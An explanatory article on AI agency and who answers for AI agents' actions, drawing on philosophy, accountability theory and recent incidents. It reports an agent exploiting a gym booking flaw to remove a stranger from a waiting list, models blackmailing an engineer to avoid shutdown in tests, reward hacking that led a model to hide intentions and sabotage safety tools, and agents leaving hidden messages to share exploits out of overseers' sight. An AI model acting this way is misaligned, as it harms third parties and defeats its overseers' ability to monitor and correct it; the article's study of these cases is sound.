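# Sociotechnical agency in AI systems and the division of accountability among developers, users and software

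## What agency, responsibility and accountability mean

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Such agents write code, send email and spend money. People who study them disagree about whether the software itself acts or only carries out what people set in motion, and about who should answer for the damage it does. Sociotechnical views hold that the capacity to act belongs to a whole arrangement of people, organisations, data and software rather than to any single part. Some of the disagreement is about words, because philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists use "agent" and "responsible" in different senses.

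### The parties behind one booking

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026), who founded an AI company, imagines a parent asking an agent to plan a family holiday for no more than $5,000. The result is nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend, a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that dropped the checked bags without notice. The parent had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman names five parties that might bear the loss: the user, if the request was unclear; the company behind the model, if the model misunderstood the request; the airline or other merchant, if its own agent bargained for a worse deal; the platform that ranked the options; and the payment company. According to Wagman, existing procedures for disputed payments do not make clear which of them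 should bear it.

A fuller list separates the provider's roles and also includes the people who supplied data and those affected by the result.

| Party | Part in the holiday booking |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model, and so shapes how it reads a phrase such as "near the beach" |
| Agent builder | Writes the software that lets the model search, compare and pay |
| Deployer | Configures the agent and puts it to work, as a travel company might for its customers |
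| User | Gives the agent the task and the budget |
| Data suppliers | Provide the text used in training, and the listings, maps and prices that the agent consults |
| Merchants and intermediaries | Sell the flights and rooms, rank the options, move the money |
| People affected | Take the trip, in this case a family most of whom chose nothing |

One organisation may fill several rows. "Developer" can mean either of the first two, which are often the same company. OpenAI trains the models, builds the agents and runs the service behind ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature it launched in November 2026. At launch, users still had to approve each purchase, which kept them directly involved in the outcome. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, since an agent that needs approval for everything only makes checkout faster.

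The parties and the software make up a sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations, rules, data and software produce outcomes together. The idea is useful when an outcome depends on how the parts fit. For example, Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and orders the shirt anyway. Weeks earlier, the user may have given the agent standing permission to shop. The permission is an access token, a piece of data that the retailer's system accepts as evidence of authority. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider. The retailer receives a valid token and fills the order, and the payment service records a charge. All three sets of records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The software acted against its instruction,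 but the error led to a purchase because the retailer could not check what the user had asked for.

### Two senses of agency

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, distinguish causal agency from intentional agency. Causal agency is making a difference to what happens, and any artifact can have it. Intentional agency is acting from intentions, so that the chain of causes begins with something the agent meant to do. In their example, an alarm clock and a friend can both get somebody out of the house on time. People may praise the friend for remembering the time, but nobody seriously praises the clock for ringing or takes it to court for staying silent.

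Philosophers usually mean the intentional kind of agency. In a very broad sense, agency is "virtually everywhere", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, because everything that enters into causal relations acts on something else. The modern form of the narrower sense comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action in terms of intentional action. On their view, people can also do things unintentionally. Someone who intends only to turn on a light, but alerts a burglar by doing so, has still alerted the burglar. The parent in the holiday case is harder to classify. They meant to send the agent off and did not mean for the wrong weekend to be booked, but a long series of steps that they neither took nor saw came in between.

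On the most widely held theory, an action is intentional if the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. Researchers disagree about whether software has such states. Johnson and Verdicchio think that talk of a program's intentions is metaphor, while philosophers who ascribe mental states wherever doing so predicts behaviour well have no obvious reason to exclude machines.

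Computer scientists call programs agents without waiting for that dispute to end. In their field, Johnson and Verdicchio explain, the operations of a program or robot count as actions, and the word "artificial" records only that those actions are computational. The looser word does useful work, because it sorts one design of system from another. A program that recognises handwritten digits makes predictions and stops there, so researchers do not usually call it an agent. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, checks the floor for dust and switches itself on and off has some claim to the name, according to Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

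- representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it
- having goals and directing resources at them
- assigning expected values to possible behaviours
- choosing and starting a behaviour on that basis
- planning over time and monitoring itself
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

An engineer can test for most of these. The vacuum scores low on the list but still differs in kind from a speck of dust that a draught blows along the same path. Chai and Railton add that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, which then work out their own sub-goals and plans.

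The loose sense of "agent", meaning anything that brings about an effect, is also the older one in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace the word to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that can act on matter. Johnson and Verdicchio accuse some AI researchers of moving between the loose and intentional senses without noticing. These researchers call a program an agent because of what it brings about, and then credit its successors with drives, interests and intentions. Calling a program an "AI agent" does not establish whether it has intentional agency.

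### Five things that "responsible" can mean

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "agency". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four senses of the word, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. For AI agents, a slightly different division is more useful, one that separates the duty to explain an outcome from liability for it.

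Causal responsibility for an outcome means having caused it or helped to cause it, and does not imply fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has certainly helped to cause it, though whether they are blameworthy is open to question.

A person can cause harm without being to blame for it, and philosophers often analyse the further requirements for blame as control and knowledge. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on the criminal law, illustrates both conditions with a visitor who breaks a Ming vase. In one version, a running child shoves the visitor, who stumbles into the vase. In another, the visitor opens a door, unaware that somebody has just put the vase behind it. The visitor is not to blame in either version, having lacked control in the first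 and knowledge in the second.

Responsibility can also mean a forward-looking duty to make sure that things turn out a certain way, or to repair them if they do not. A babysitter, for example, is responsible for the children even on an evening when nothing goes wrong. "Moral responsibility" can refer to such a duty or to being a fitting target of praise or blame, and readers can tell which only from the context.

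Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but scholars of AI have widely adopted his definition. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, but Bovens insists that they be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely providing information. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because open records help a forum but do not guarantee that any particular body will examine them. The records of the shirt purchase are transparency at best, and there would be accountability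 only if somebody could make the provider explain them and could act on the answer.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, read Bovens's definition as leaving four things to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not be whoever caused the harm. A society may choose a company officer because of the post, or a firm because it has the money or can give the explanation. Having to explain is also different from being at fault. In another example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, a driver hits a parked car when the driver's well-maintained steering suddenly fails. The parked car's owner can fairly demand an explanation, and can fairly resent a driver who walks off without giving one, but has no ground for blame once the driver has explained.

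Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It often follows fault but does not always require it. The same article describes an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled waters, which a person can commit without knowing it or having any reasonable chance of knowing. The article calls such convictions unjust because a conviction condemns a person as well as imposing a penalty. This objection applies less to rules that only shift financial losses. Wagman recalls that when the card industry introduced chip cards, it made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. The rule gave those parties a strong reason to upgrade, even though the counterfeiters had committed the fraud.

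The five kinds of responsibility usually occur together, so people confuse them. A variant of the family holiday example shows each one without the others. Suppose the agent chose the wrong weekend because the user's four-year-old, playing with a tablet, had moved an entry in the family calendar. The child caused the mistake but bears none of the other four kinds of responsibility. A malicious stranger had posted false dates on a web page that the agent never opened. He deserves blame, although he had no effect on the booking, is not in charge of the trip, answers to nobody and owes no compensation. A neighbour who notices the dates on the tickets the day before departure has a duty to ring the family, despite having caused nothing and done nothing wrong, and no court or other body could demand the call. A manager who joined the travel company after the booking is accountable because she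 has to explain the mistake to an ombudsman, who can question her and publish a critical finding. Other staff put the trip right, and the company pays for it. The family's insurer is liable under its policy, although nobody expects it to justify how the agent planned the trip.

Cooper and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, under which a person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault. The stranger is therefore to blame for the attempt but not for the spoilt weekend.

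### Why agency does not settle who answers

In the holiday example, whether the software has agency is a separate question from who answers for what it does. Even if the software acted, it is not necessarily responsible, and if it did not act, the responsibility does not necessarily fall on whoever was using it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people generally think animals and very young children lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires, even though they can act. Likewise, an AI agent might have intentions of some kind and still not be an appropriate target for blame. Even if it had intentions, the deployer would still have to explain the booking and pay for it.

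If the software has only causal agency, then only people can be blamed, but this does not settle which of the people and organisations in the table are to blame. Perhaps none of them are, because each lacked control or knowledge, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The law does not always require intention. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, cites recklessness, negligence and strict liability as ideas under which people answer for effects that did not come from anything they intentionally did or left undone.

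Johnson and Verdicchio deliberately separate agency from responsibility. They attribute agency jointly to the people who set a goal, the people who design an artifact to meet it, and the artifact itself, which they call triadic agency, but they assign responsibility only to humans. They argue that responsibility is a mechanism for motivating people, and that it belongs with those who can make harm less likely. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace objects to views of this type because blame is a response to what a particular person did wrong, and an account based on good effects leaves this attitude out. Critics also worry that such an account could, in exceptional cases, justify treating an innocent person as blameworthy. But the separation does not depend on Johnson and Verdicchio's reason for it, since the cases of the young child and of strict liability support it without any theory of what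 blame is for.

The first question bears on the second in one respect. Only an agent of the right kind can be blamed, so good evidence that software had intentions and could respond to moral reasons would make it a candidate for blame too. That evidence would not settle what the developer, the deployer and the user each owed the family.

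## How an AI agent gets its goals and their weights

Several people and organisations set an AI agent's goals, at different times and mostly without seeing one another's choices. They also affect the goals' weights, meaning how much one goal counts relative to another when they conflict. In an Australian case in August 2026, the outcome depended on a weight that nobody had stated.

According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man's AI assistant found a security flaw in a fitness booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When he later asked it to move him up the waiting list for a full class, it discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it took a stranger off the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which advises the public on cyber security, adds that the user had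 not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the stranger lost a place in the class itself, but the other two sources say it was a place on the waiting list.

The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* identifies the assistant as OpenClaw, open-source agent software running on Anthropic's Claude model, and names the user only as Andrew. Anthropic trained the model, OpenClaw's programmers wrote the software around it, Andrew made the request, and the gym used a booking system that lacked an obvious check. Axios writes that across dozens of AI breaches, people defined the objective and the agents improvised the means. That fits the gym case, except that Andrew's objective was incomplete because he had not told the agent how much the stranger's place mattered.

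### The waiting list as a weighted sum

Suppose that an agent gave each option open to it a score:

score = w_task × success − w_harm × harm

Success is the chance that the user gets what he asked for, harm is the damage to other people on a scale from 0 to 1, and w_task and w_harm are the goal weights. Waiting in line has a success of 0.2 and a harm of 0, while displacing a stranger has a success of 1 and a harm of 1. If w_task is 1, waiting scores 0.2 and displacement scores 1 − w_harm, so displacement wins whenever w_harm is below 0.8. An agent with a w_harm of 0.5 displaces the stranger (0.5 against 0.2), and one with a w_harm of 0.9 waits (0.1 against 0.2).

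The sum uses invented numbers to illustrate what could have protected the stranger. An agent built on a language model does not necessarily compute anything like it. The model produces text and commands piece by piece, and people have to infer its priorities from what it tends to do.

An agent can give real weight to other people and still push them aside. With a harm weight of 0.7, the agent removes the stranger from the list only because waiting is so unlikely to work. If waiting had a 0.4 chance of success, it would score 0.4 against 0.3 for displacement, and the agent would leave the list alone. The user's tone can matter too. If Andrew had said that he had to get in whatever it took, this might have raised w_task to 1.5. An agent with a harm weight of 1 would then switch from waiting (0.2 against 0) to displacing the stranger (0.5 against 0.3), even though its harm weight had not changed.

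The agent might also misjudge the harm. If it put the harm at 0.3 because it reasoned that this was only a waiting list, displacement would score 0.7 even with a harm weight of 1. To an observer, this would look the same as indifference, but the remedy is different. The agent's priorities may be fine, but it needs to better understand how its actions affect other people.

Capability also matters, because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same priorities. An agent that never noticed the flaw would have waited, whatever its weights. If the booking system had refused the cancellation, displacement could not have succeeded, and the agent would have waited at any harm weight.

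### Who decides at each stage

Different parties control different terms of the sum, and each sees only part of what the others have done.

| Stage | Who decides | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model developer, who selects it; its writers rarely know | The text, in quantities too large to read | What to include, leave out or add |
| Examples, rewards and written specification | The model developer | Test results, for the situations somebody thought to test | The examples, the rewards, the wording |
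| System prompt and permissions | The deployer, within limits set by the developer and the agent software | Its own configuration and records, but usually not the training data | Standing instructions, tools, accounts, approval steps |
| The task | The user | The request, and whatever progress the agent reports | The wording, the budget, whether to stop |
| Subgoals | The software, as it works | Its instructions and the results of its actions so far | The plan, but not normally its own training |

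One person can occupy two of these rows. For example, someone who installs and configures open-source software such as OpenClaw for their own use is both its deployer and its user.

### Training text, rewards and written specifications

A developer first trains a language model to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Most of the people who wrote that text were not trying to influence an AI system, but their writing may still affect its priorities. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why older Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes this to Anthropic's safety training at the time, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and left out tasks in which the model used tools. Where that training gave no guidance, the model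 treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way its pretraining text had led it to expect an AI to behave. Much of that expectation probably came from science fiction.

Two findings support this explanation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", as if the safety training had attached to a particular character. The researchers also trained a model on AI-written stories in which fictional AIs behaved well, and it misbehaved less afterwards, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The test does not show which older stories caused the misbehavior. Whether anyone who supplies text shares responsibility for it is a separate question.

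After pretraining, the developer trains the model on examples of good responses. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever scored well. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a preference model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people would favour. Engineers choose the examples and rewards, but they don't set w_harm directly and have to run tests to find out what tendency the model has developed. Preference models can also be unreliable. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to pick out good examples for the dilemmas, the results were worse than with a simpler filter. They concluded that the preference model was poor at judging how an AI should behave in those dilemmas.

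Developers also publish written specifications of how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents inform the public, and they can also serve as training material. For one dataset, Kutasov and colleagues divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent a user with a difficult problem for each. Claude then answered the user and rewrote the answer to fit the section more closely. People wrote the constitution and designed the procedure, but Claude wrote the training examples. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% for models trained without the rewriting step.

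### Instructions from deployers and users

Once the model is trained, a deployer can direct it through a system prompt, which the model receives before any user request. The deployer also grants permissions, such as access to an email account or a payment card. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares this arrangement with ordinary agency, such as a landlord giving authority to an estate agent. With an AI agent, the developer is a third party to the relationship and has already limited what the agent will do for its client. When a user asks for a holiday booking, the agent already has instructions from the developer and the deployer.

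These instructions can conflict, and both companies publish rules for such cases. OpenAI's Model Spec, in the December 2025 version that Krook cites, sets out a chain of command in which the higher instruction prevails. OpenAI's root rules come first, and no prompt can override them. Next, in descending order, are OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of "developers", those of users, and default guidelines that the context can override. By "developers" OpenAI means the businesses and programmers who build on its models, many of whom are deployers in the sense used here. Text on a web page or in a tool's output has no authority of its own, so an agent should not follow an instruction in a hotel listing to book the penthouse.

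The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is less strict. Under it, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, "operators" (roughly, deployers) and users, and trusts them in approximately that order. Operators can adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the operator's. But users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove. If a travel company tells Claude to offer only its partner hotels and a customer asks for the cheapest room in town, Claude can follow the company's instruction, but it should tell the customer that it cannot help with that request, so that they can look elsewhere. If the company tells Claude to deceive customers in ways that damage their interests, Claude should refuse.

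A ranking of this kind would not have settled the gym case. As far as the reports show, no instruction conflicted with Andrew's. The person who lost out had given no instructions, and so had no place in the ranking. The constitution does ask Claude to consider the interests of people it is not working for, but it leaves Claude to judge how much weight to give harm in a given case. The user's wording therefore matters more, and Krook points out that a prompt has to tell an agent its limits as well as its task. Users leave most limits out, because they would not need to tell a human assistant that other people's bookings are off limits.

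Restricting an agent's permissions can be more dependable than wording its instructions carefully, because it removes an option however the agent weighs its goals. ASD advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person approve their actions, particularly where other users may be affected. At the gym, limiting access would have helped only partly, because the agent needed the booking system to do its job, and that system also let it cancel a stranger's place. An approval step would have let Andrew decide before the cancellation took effect, provided the request showed whose place he would be taking.

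### Subgoals that form during the work

An agent has to turn a request into steps, and each step becomes a goal while the agent works on it. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), a theoretical article, describes the usual cycle, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, evaluates it and refines the plan. It also argues that such systems increasingly construct and revise their own objectives, whereas older software served fixed ones. The gym case supports a weaker claim, because the agent revised its plan but everything it did still served Andrew's aim of getting into the class. The case leaves open whether a system can have agency when people set its goals.

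Subgoals can still lead an agent to act very differently from how its developer expected. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, OpenAI described agents that had spent weeks exploiting its own testing infrastructure before they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios, the agents found that they could leave messages for later agents inside OpenAI's systems, and used them to share exploits, credentials and strategies. Researchers unknowingly deleted the messages while dealing with a server outage, but within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI had built and trained the agents and owned the computers they ran on, but it learned about the messages only when its researchers later analysed what had happened.

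An agent can also pass its subgoals to other people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website on which AI agents hire people for errands. In one listing, an agent asked for somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona at 19:30 on 13 February 2026 with a cold Pepsi. Whoever took the job would have seen the agent's version of the task, not David's original request. Krook reports that some users call the site a scam, so the listing shows what such a service makes possible but is little evidence of how often people use one.

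Developers can often follow an agent's subgoals by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has likewise reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Deployers and users of a commercial model generally have no access to its internals, so they would have to depend on the developer to do this inspection.

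### When training produces a different goal

A trained goal can differ from the intended one because the reward was wrong. Developers usually reward a stand-in for what they want, such as a program passing its tests, and a model can sometimes earn the reward by tampering with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. The damage may spread beyond the original task. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports on an Anthropic paper of November 2025 about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

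A correct reward can still produce the wrong goal if two different goals would have earned it equally well during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. For example, a developer might train a booking agent only on well-built websites that reject any attempt to change another customer's reservation. "Do whatever the site accepts" and "do what the user is entitled to do" then lead to the same actions and the same rewards, so the developer cannot tell from the training results which goal the agent has learned. The difference appears when the agent reaches a gym whose site accepts changes to other customers' reservations.

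Neither Axios nor ASD establishes whether anything like this happened inside Claude. ASD connects the gym incident with specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves the objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. That describes the behaviour well but doesn't show whether the agent gave the stranger too little weight, misjudged the harm, or had learned that anything a website permits is allowed.

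The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show more clearly how training changes behaviour, because they varied the training and kept the tests the same. The tests were three fictional situations designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it did these things, averaged over the three situations.

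| Extra training | Amount, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, in which the AI reasons more about its ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

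Training the model on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations much like the test, achieved little. Examples that also gave good reasons for the action worked far better. In the advice data, the AI was never in a dilemma itself and had no tools to misuse, so the model could not have been copying its test answers from those conversations. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader, automated assessment of misbehaviour. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and tests on a smaller model found that gains from training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

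In the blackmail test, the model is given the goal of serving American interests, then learns that a man called Kyle is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair. In a typical response before the extra training, the model reasoned that it could not serve its goal once wiped, and concluded that it should use the affair as leverage. In one response after training on the advice data, it considered five options and accepted the shutdown, reasoning that having the goal did not justify every means of pursuing it. In terms of the weighted sum, the training had raised w_harm, while the goal in the instructions stayed the same.

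Training can also improve a test score without improving much else. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues consider such narrow training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. They also acknowledge limits to their better results. The tests cover a few fictional situations, the experiments used small and mid-sized models from a single company, and the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where the rewards encourage cheating.

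Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic describes models that acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, such as to protect another model or to steer a human colleague. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended goals and values, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then the unwanted behaviour included cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to unfamiliar situations better than direct training did, and Lindsey reports that such success is far from typical. A developer can write down the priorities it intends, train a model towards them and test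 the result, and still not know what the model will do when, for example, a gym's booking system lacks a check.

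## Whether a system whose goals people set can have agency

When an AI assistant took a stranger off a gym's waiting list, it was pursuing a goal that its user, Andrew, had given it, and its general tendencies came from Anthropic's training. Some philosophers conclude that such a system is not really an agent, because its goals are other people's. They disagree about how much agency this rules out, and they add other requirements for agency, such as consciousness or the ability to revise one's values.

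### Three versions of the argument from external goals

The most moderate version comes from Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*:

1. A system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, has minimal agency.
2. Only a system that pursues its own goals has the more advanced agency that moral responsibility requires.
3. The higher-level goals of an AI system belong to the people who research, design and approve it. Any goals that the system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve these.
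4. So an AI system can have minimal agency, but this agency depends on human goals, and only humans are morally responsible.

Popa's main example is software that monitors a patient's mental health and, when the information is ambiguous, overestimates the risk of self-harm. To explain this bias, one has to know not only how the software works but also that its designers wanted to encourage patients to seek help. Popa extends the point to artificial organisms that might one day reproduce. Scientists could build them that way because it costs less than making each generation from scratch. The offspring would then exist to serve a research project, unlike animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction serve nobody's project.

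Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, denies AI systems any meaningful agency:

1. Agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility.
2. AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and have no internal representation of the situation.
3. They behave deterministically, except where developers have deliberately built in randomness.
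4. So AI systems are tools, though complex ones, and have no agency in a meaningful sense.

Rehak stresses that manufacturers and operators modify a system whenever it fails to serve their purposes, as people do with tools. Rehak also worries that talk of independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy these systems.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, put more emphasis on what a system can do with its goals once it has them:

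1. Even a basic agent, such as a bacterium, adapts to its surroundings in pursuit of its own objectives.
2. A fully autonomous agent also sets its own goals, chooses from an adequate range of worthwhile options, and can reflect on its values and revise them.
3. Current AI systems pursue objectives that people specified, and weigh options against criteria that people imposed through training, data and feedback.
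4. They cannot critically revise those criteria.
5. So current AI systems lack autonomous agency, and do not even have the basic kind.

Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. The comparison doesn't support their full conclusion, because someone raised under oppression may lack autonomy but still cooks, argues and goes to work, which are plainly actions. To deny AI systems basic agency as well, Formosa and colleagues need their other claim, that these systems are too rigid to adapt to the world as a bacterium does. They leave open whether future systems could adapt better.

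### Accounts that set a lower bar

Philosophers have usually taken human intentional action as their model of agency. According to Pacherie's *Agency* (2026), this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms. Several accounts therefore start with those simpler forms, and most of them don't mention where a system's goals came from.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. In his view, any system that people can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Andrew's assistant seems to qualify. Suppose an observer credits it with the goal of getting Andrew into the class and the belief that the site lets it cancel other people's places. The observer can then predict that it will try another route if the cancellation fails, and that it will not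 cancel the stranger's place if another comes free first. These predictions would be just as good if the assistant had come up with the goal by itself.

The test excludes some things. Dung (2025) points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that saying a pocket calculator wants to get sums right does not help anyone predict it, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining. Semler (2025) argues in a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, that the AI systems of the time also failed the test, and lacked mental states even on views like Dennett's. Whether Andrew's assistant passes depends on whether a plainer description would predict its behaviour equally well. An observer could say that it produces whatever text usually followed similar requests in its training, but that would be little help in predicting what it will do on a booking site with an unusual flaw.

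Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, leave beliefs and goals out altogether. They propose three conditions:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets the three conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Andrew sees only his own messages and the resulting bookings. At that level the assistant meets all three, since it answers him, keeps working between his messages, and changes its methods once it discovers what the site allows. An engineer who can see every input to the model, however, finds that almost every step responds to something, such as a web page or an error message, and that the numbers training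 fixed inside the model stay the same throughout.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use this difference to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They separate the user's view of an agent from the designer's, and imagine an agent that runs on a table of rules it cannot modify. They argue that such an agent is clearly unlike a human being from the designer's point of view, that it is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

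Floridi and Sanders call some software a moral agent, but in a sense that requires no free will, mental states or responsibility. On their account, an agent is good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that no customer loses a place without agreeing to it, Andrew's assistant was evil, but this only classifies what it did and doesn't require anyone to blame it.

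A third account, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), does include goals, and Popa relies on it. On Popa's reading, a minimal agent is distinguishable from its environment and acts in that environment by itself, according to a goal or norm. Andrew's assistant found and carried out the cancellation by itself, working towards a goal. The assistant's separation from its environment is less clear, because it combined a model on remote servers, the OpenClaw software and Andrew's gym account, and an observer has to decide where its boundary lies.

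Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition is stricter than the version Popa uses. It requires an agent to define its own boundary and to help sustain itself through its own actions. A living cell does both, by maintaining its membrane and taking in nutrients. The assistant does not meet the full definition, because taking a stranger off a waiting list did nothing to keep the assistant running. Popa's conclusion that AI has minimal agency therefore depends on the looser version.

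### Johnson's reply to Floridi and Sanders

Before developing the idea of triadic agency with Verdicchio, Johnson (2006) argued in *Computer systems* that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. Johnson accepts that people can describe a computer at many levels of abstraction, but denies that every level suits a debate about moral agency. In Johnson's view, a description that omits the people who design and use a system omits what gives its behaviour moral meaning.

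Johnson takes five conditions for action from the philosophical tradition:

1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The mental states cause this outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on somebody whom it can help or harm.

Computers easily meet the last four conditions, with internal states in place of mental ones. The gym assistant's internal processing caused it to send a request to the booking system, the waiting list changed, and a stranger lost a place. Johnson thinks that computers fail the first condition because, even if their states counted as mental, they would still lack an intention to act, which comes from an agent's freedom. Johnson illustrates this with two men, John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her and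 see a gun within reach. Only John forms the intention to act, and he shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom.

Johnson does not conclude that artifacts are morally neutral. No one planned a stone's properties, but a designer makes a landmine to explode under pressure, and soldiers choose where to lay it. If a child steps on it many years later, the intentions of the designer and soldiers explain why it was there and why it exploded, although none of them meant to kill that child. Johnson says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and learns better ways to break into them. The designer and the user may no longer know exactly how it works, but this only means that they took a risk when they made and released it.

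The landmine is a good example of something that matters morally without being an agent. Johnson's case against computers ever having intentions is weaker. Johnson describes human freedom as somewhat mysterious and says we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it in the way that matters for morality. That uncertainty is a reason to suspend judgement, but Johnson concludes that computers can never be moral agents by themselves. The argument also does not address the weaker kinds of agency that animals and young children have.

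### What makes a system more or less of an agent

Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. A system may score high on one and low on another, but it needs at least minimal goal-directedness to count as an agent.

| Dimension | Minimal level | Higher level | Andrew's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Crediting it with goals helps people to predict it | It estimates what each action would lead to, and how valuable that would be, before choosing | At least minimal, since it found its own route to the place Andrew wanted |
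| Autonomy | It starts acting without someone activating it | It also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop new goals | Mixed: Andrew's request set it going, but it discovered the flaw itself |
| Efficacy | It controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises | It acts on the physical world with no help or monitoring | In between: it changed a real waiting list without approval, but only through a website |
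| Planning | It has learned that a step can be worth taking for what it makes possible later | It makes coherent plans over long periods | At least minimal, since removing the stranger was useful only as a step |
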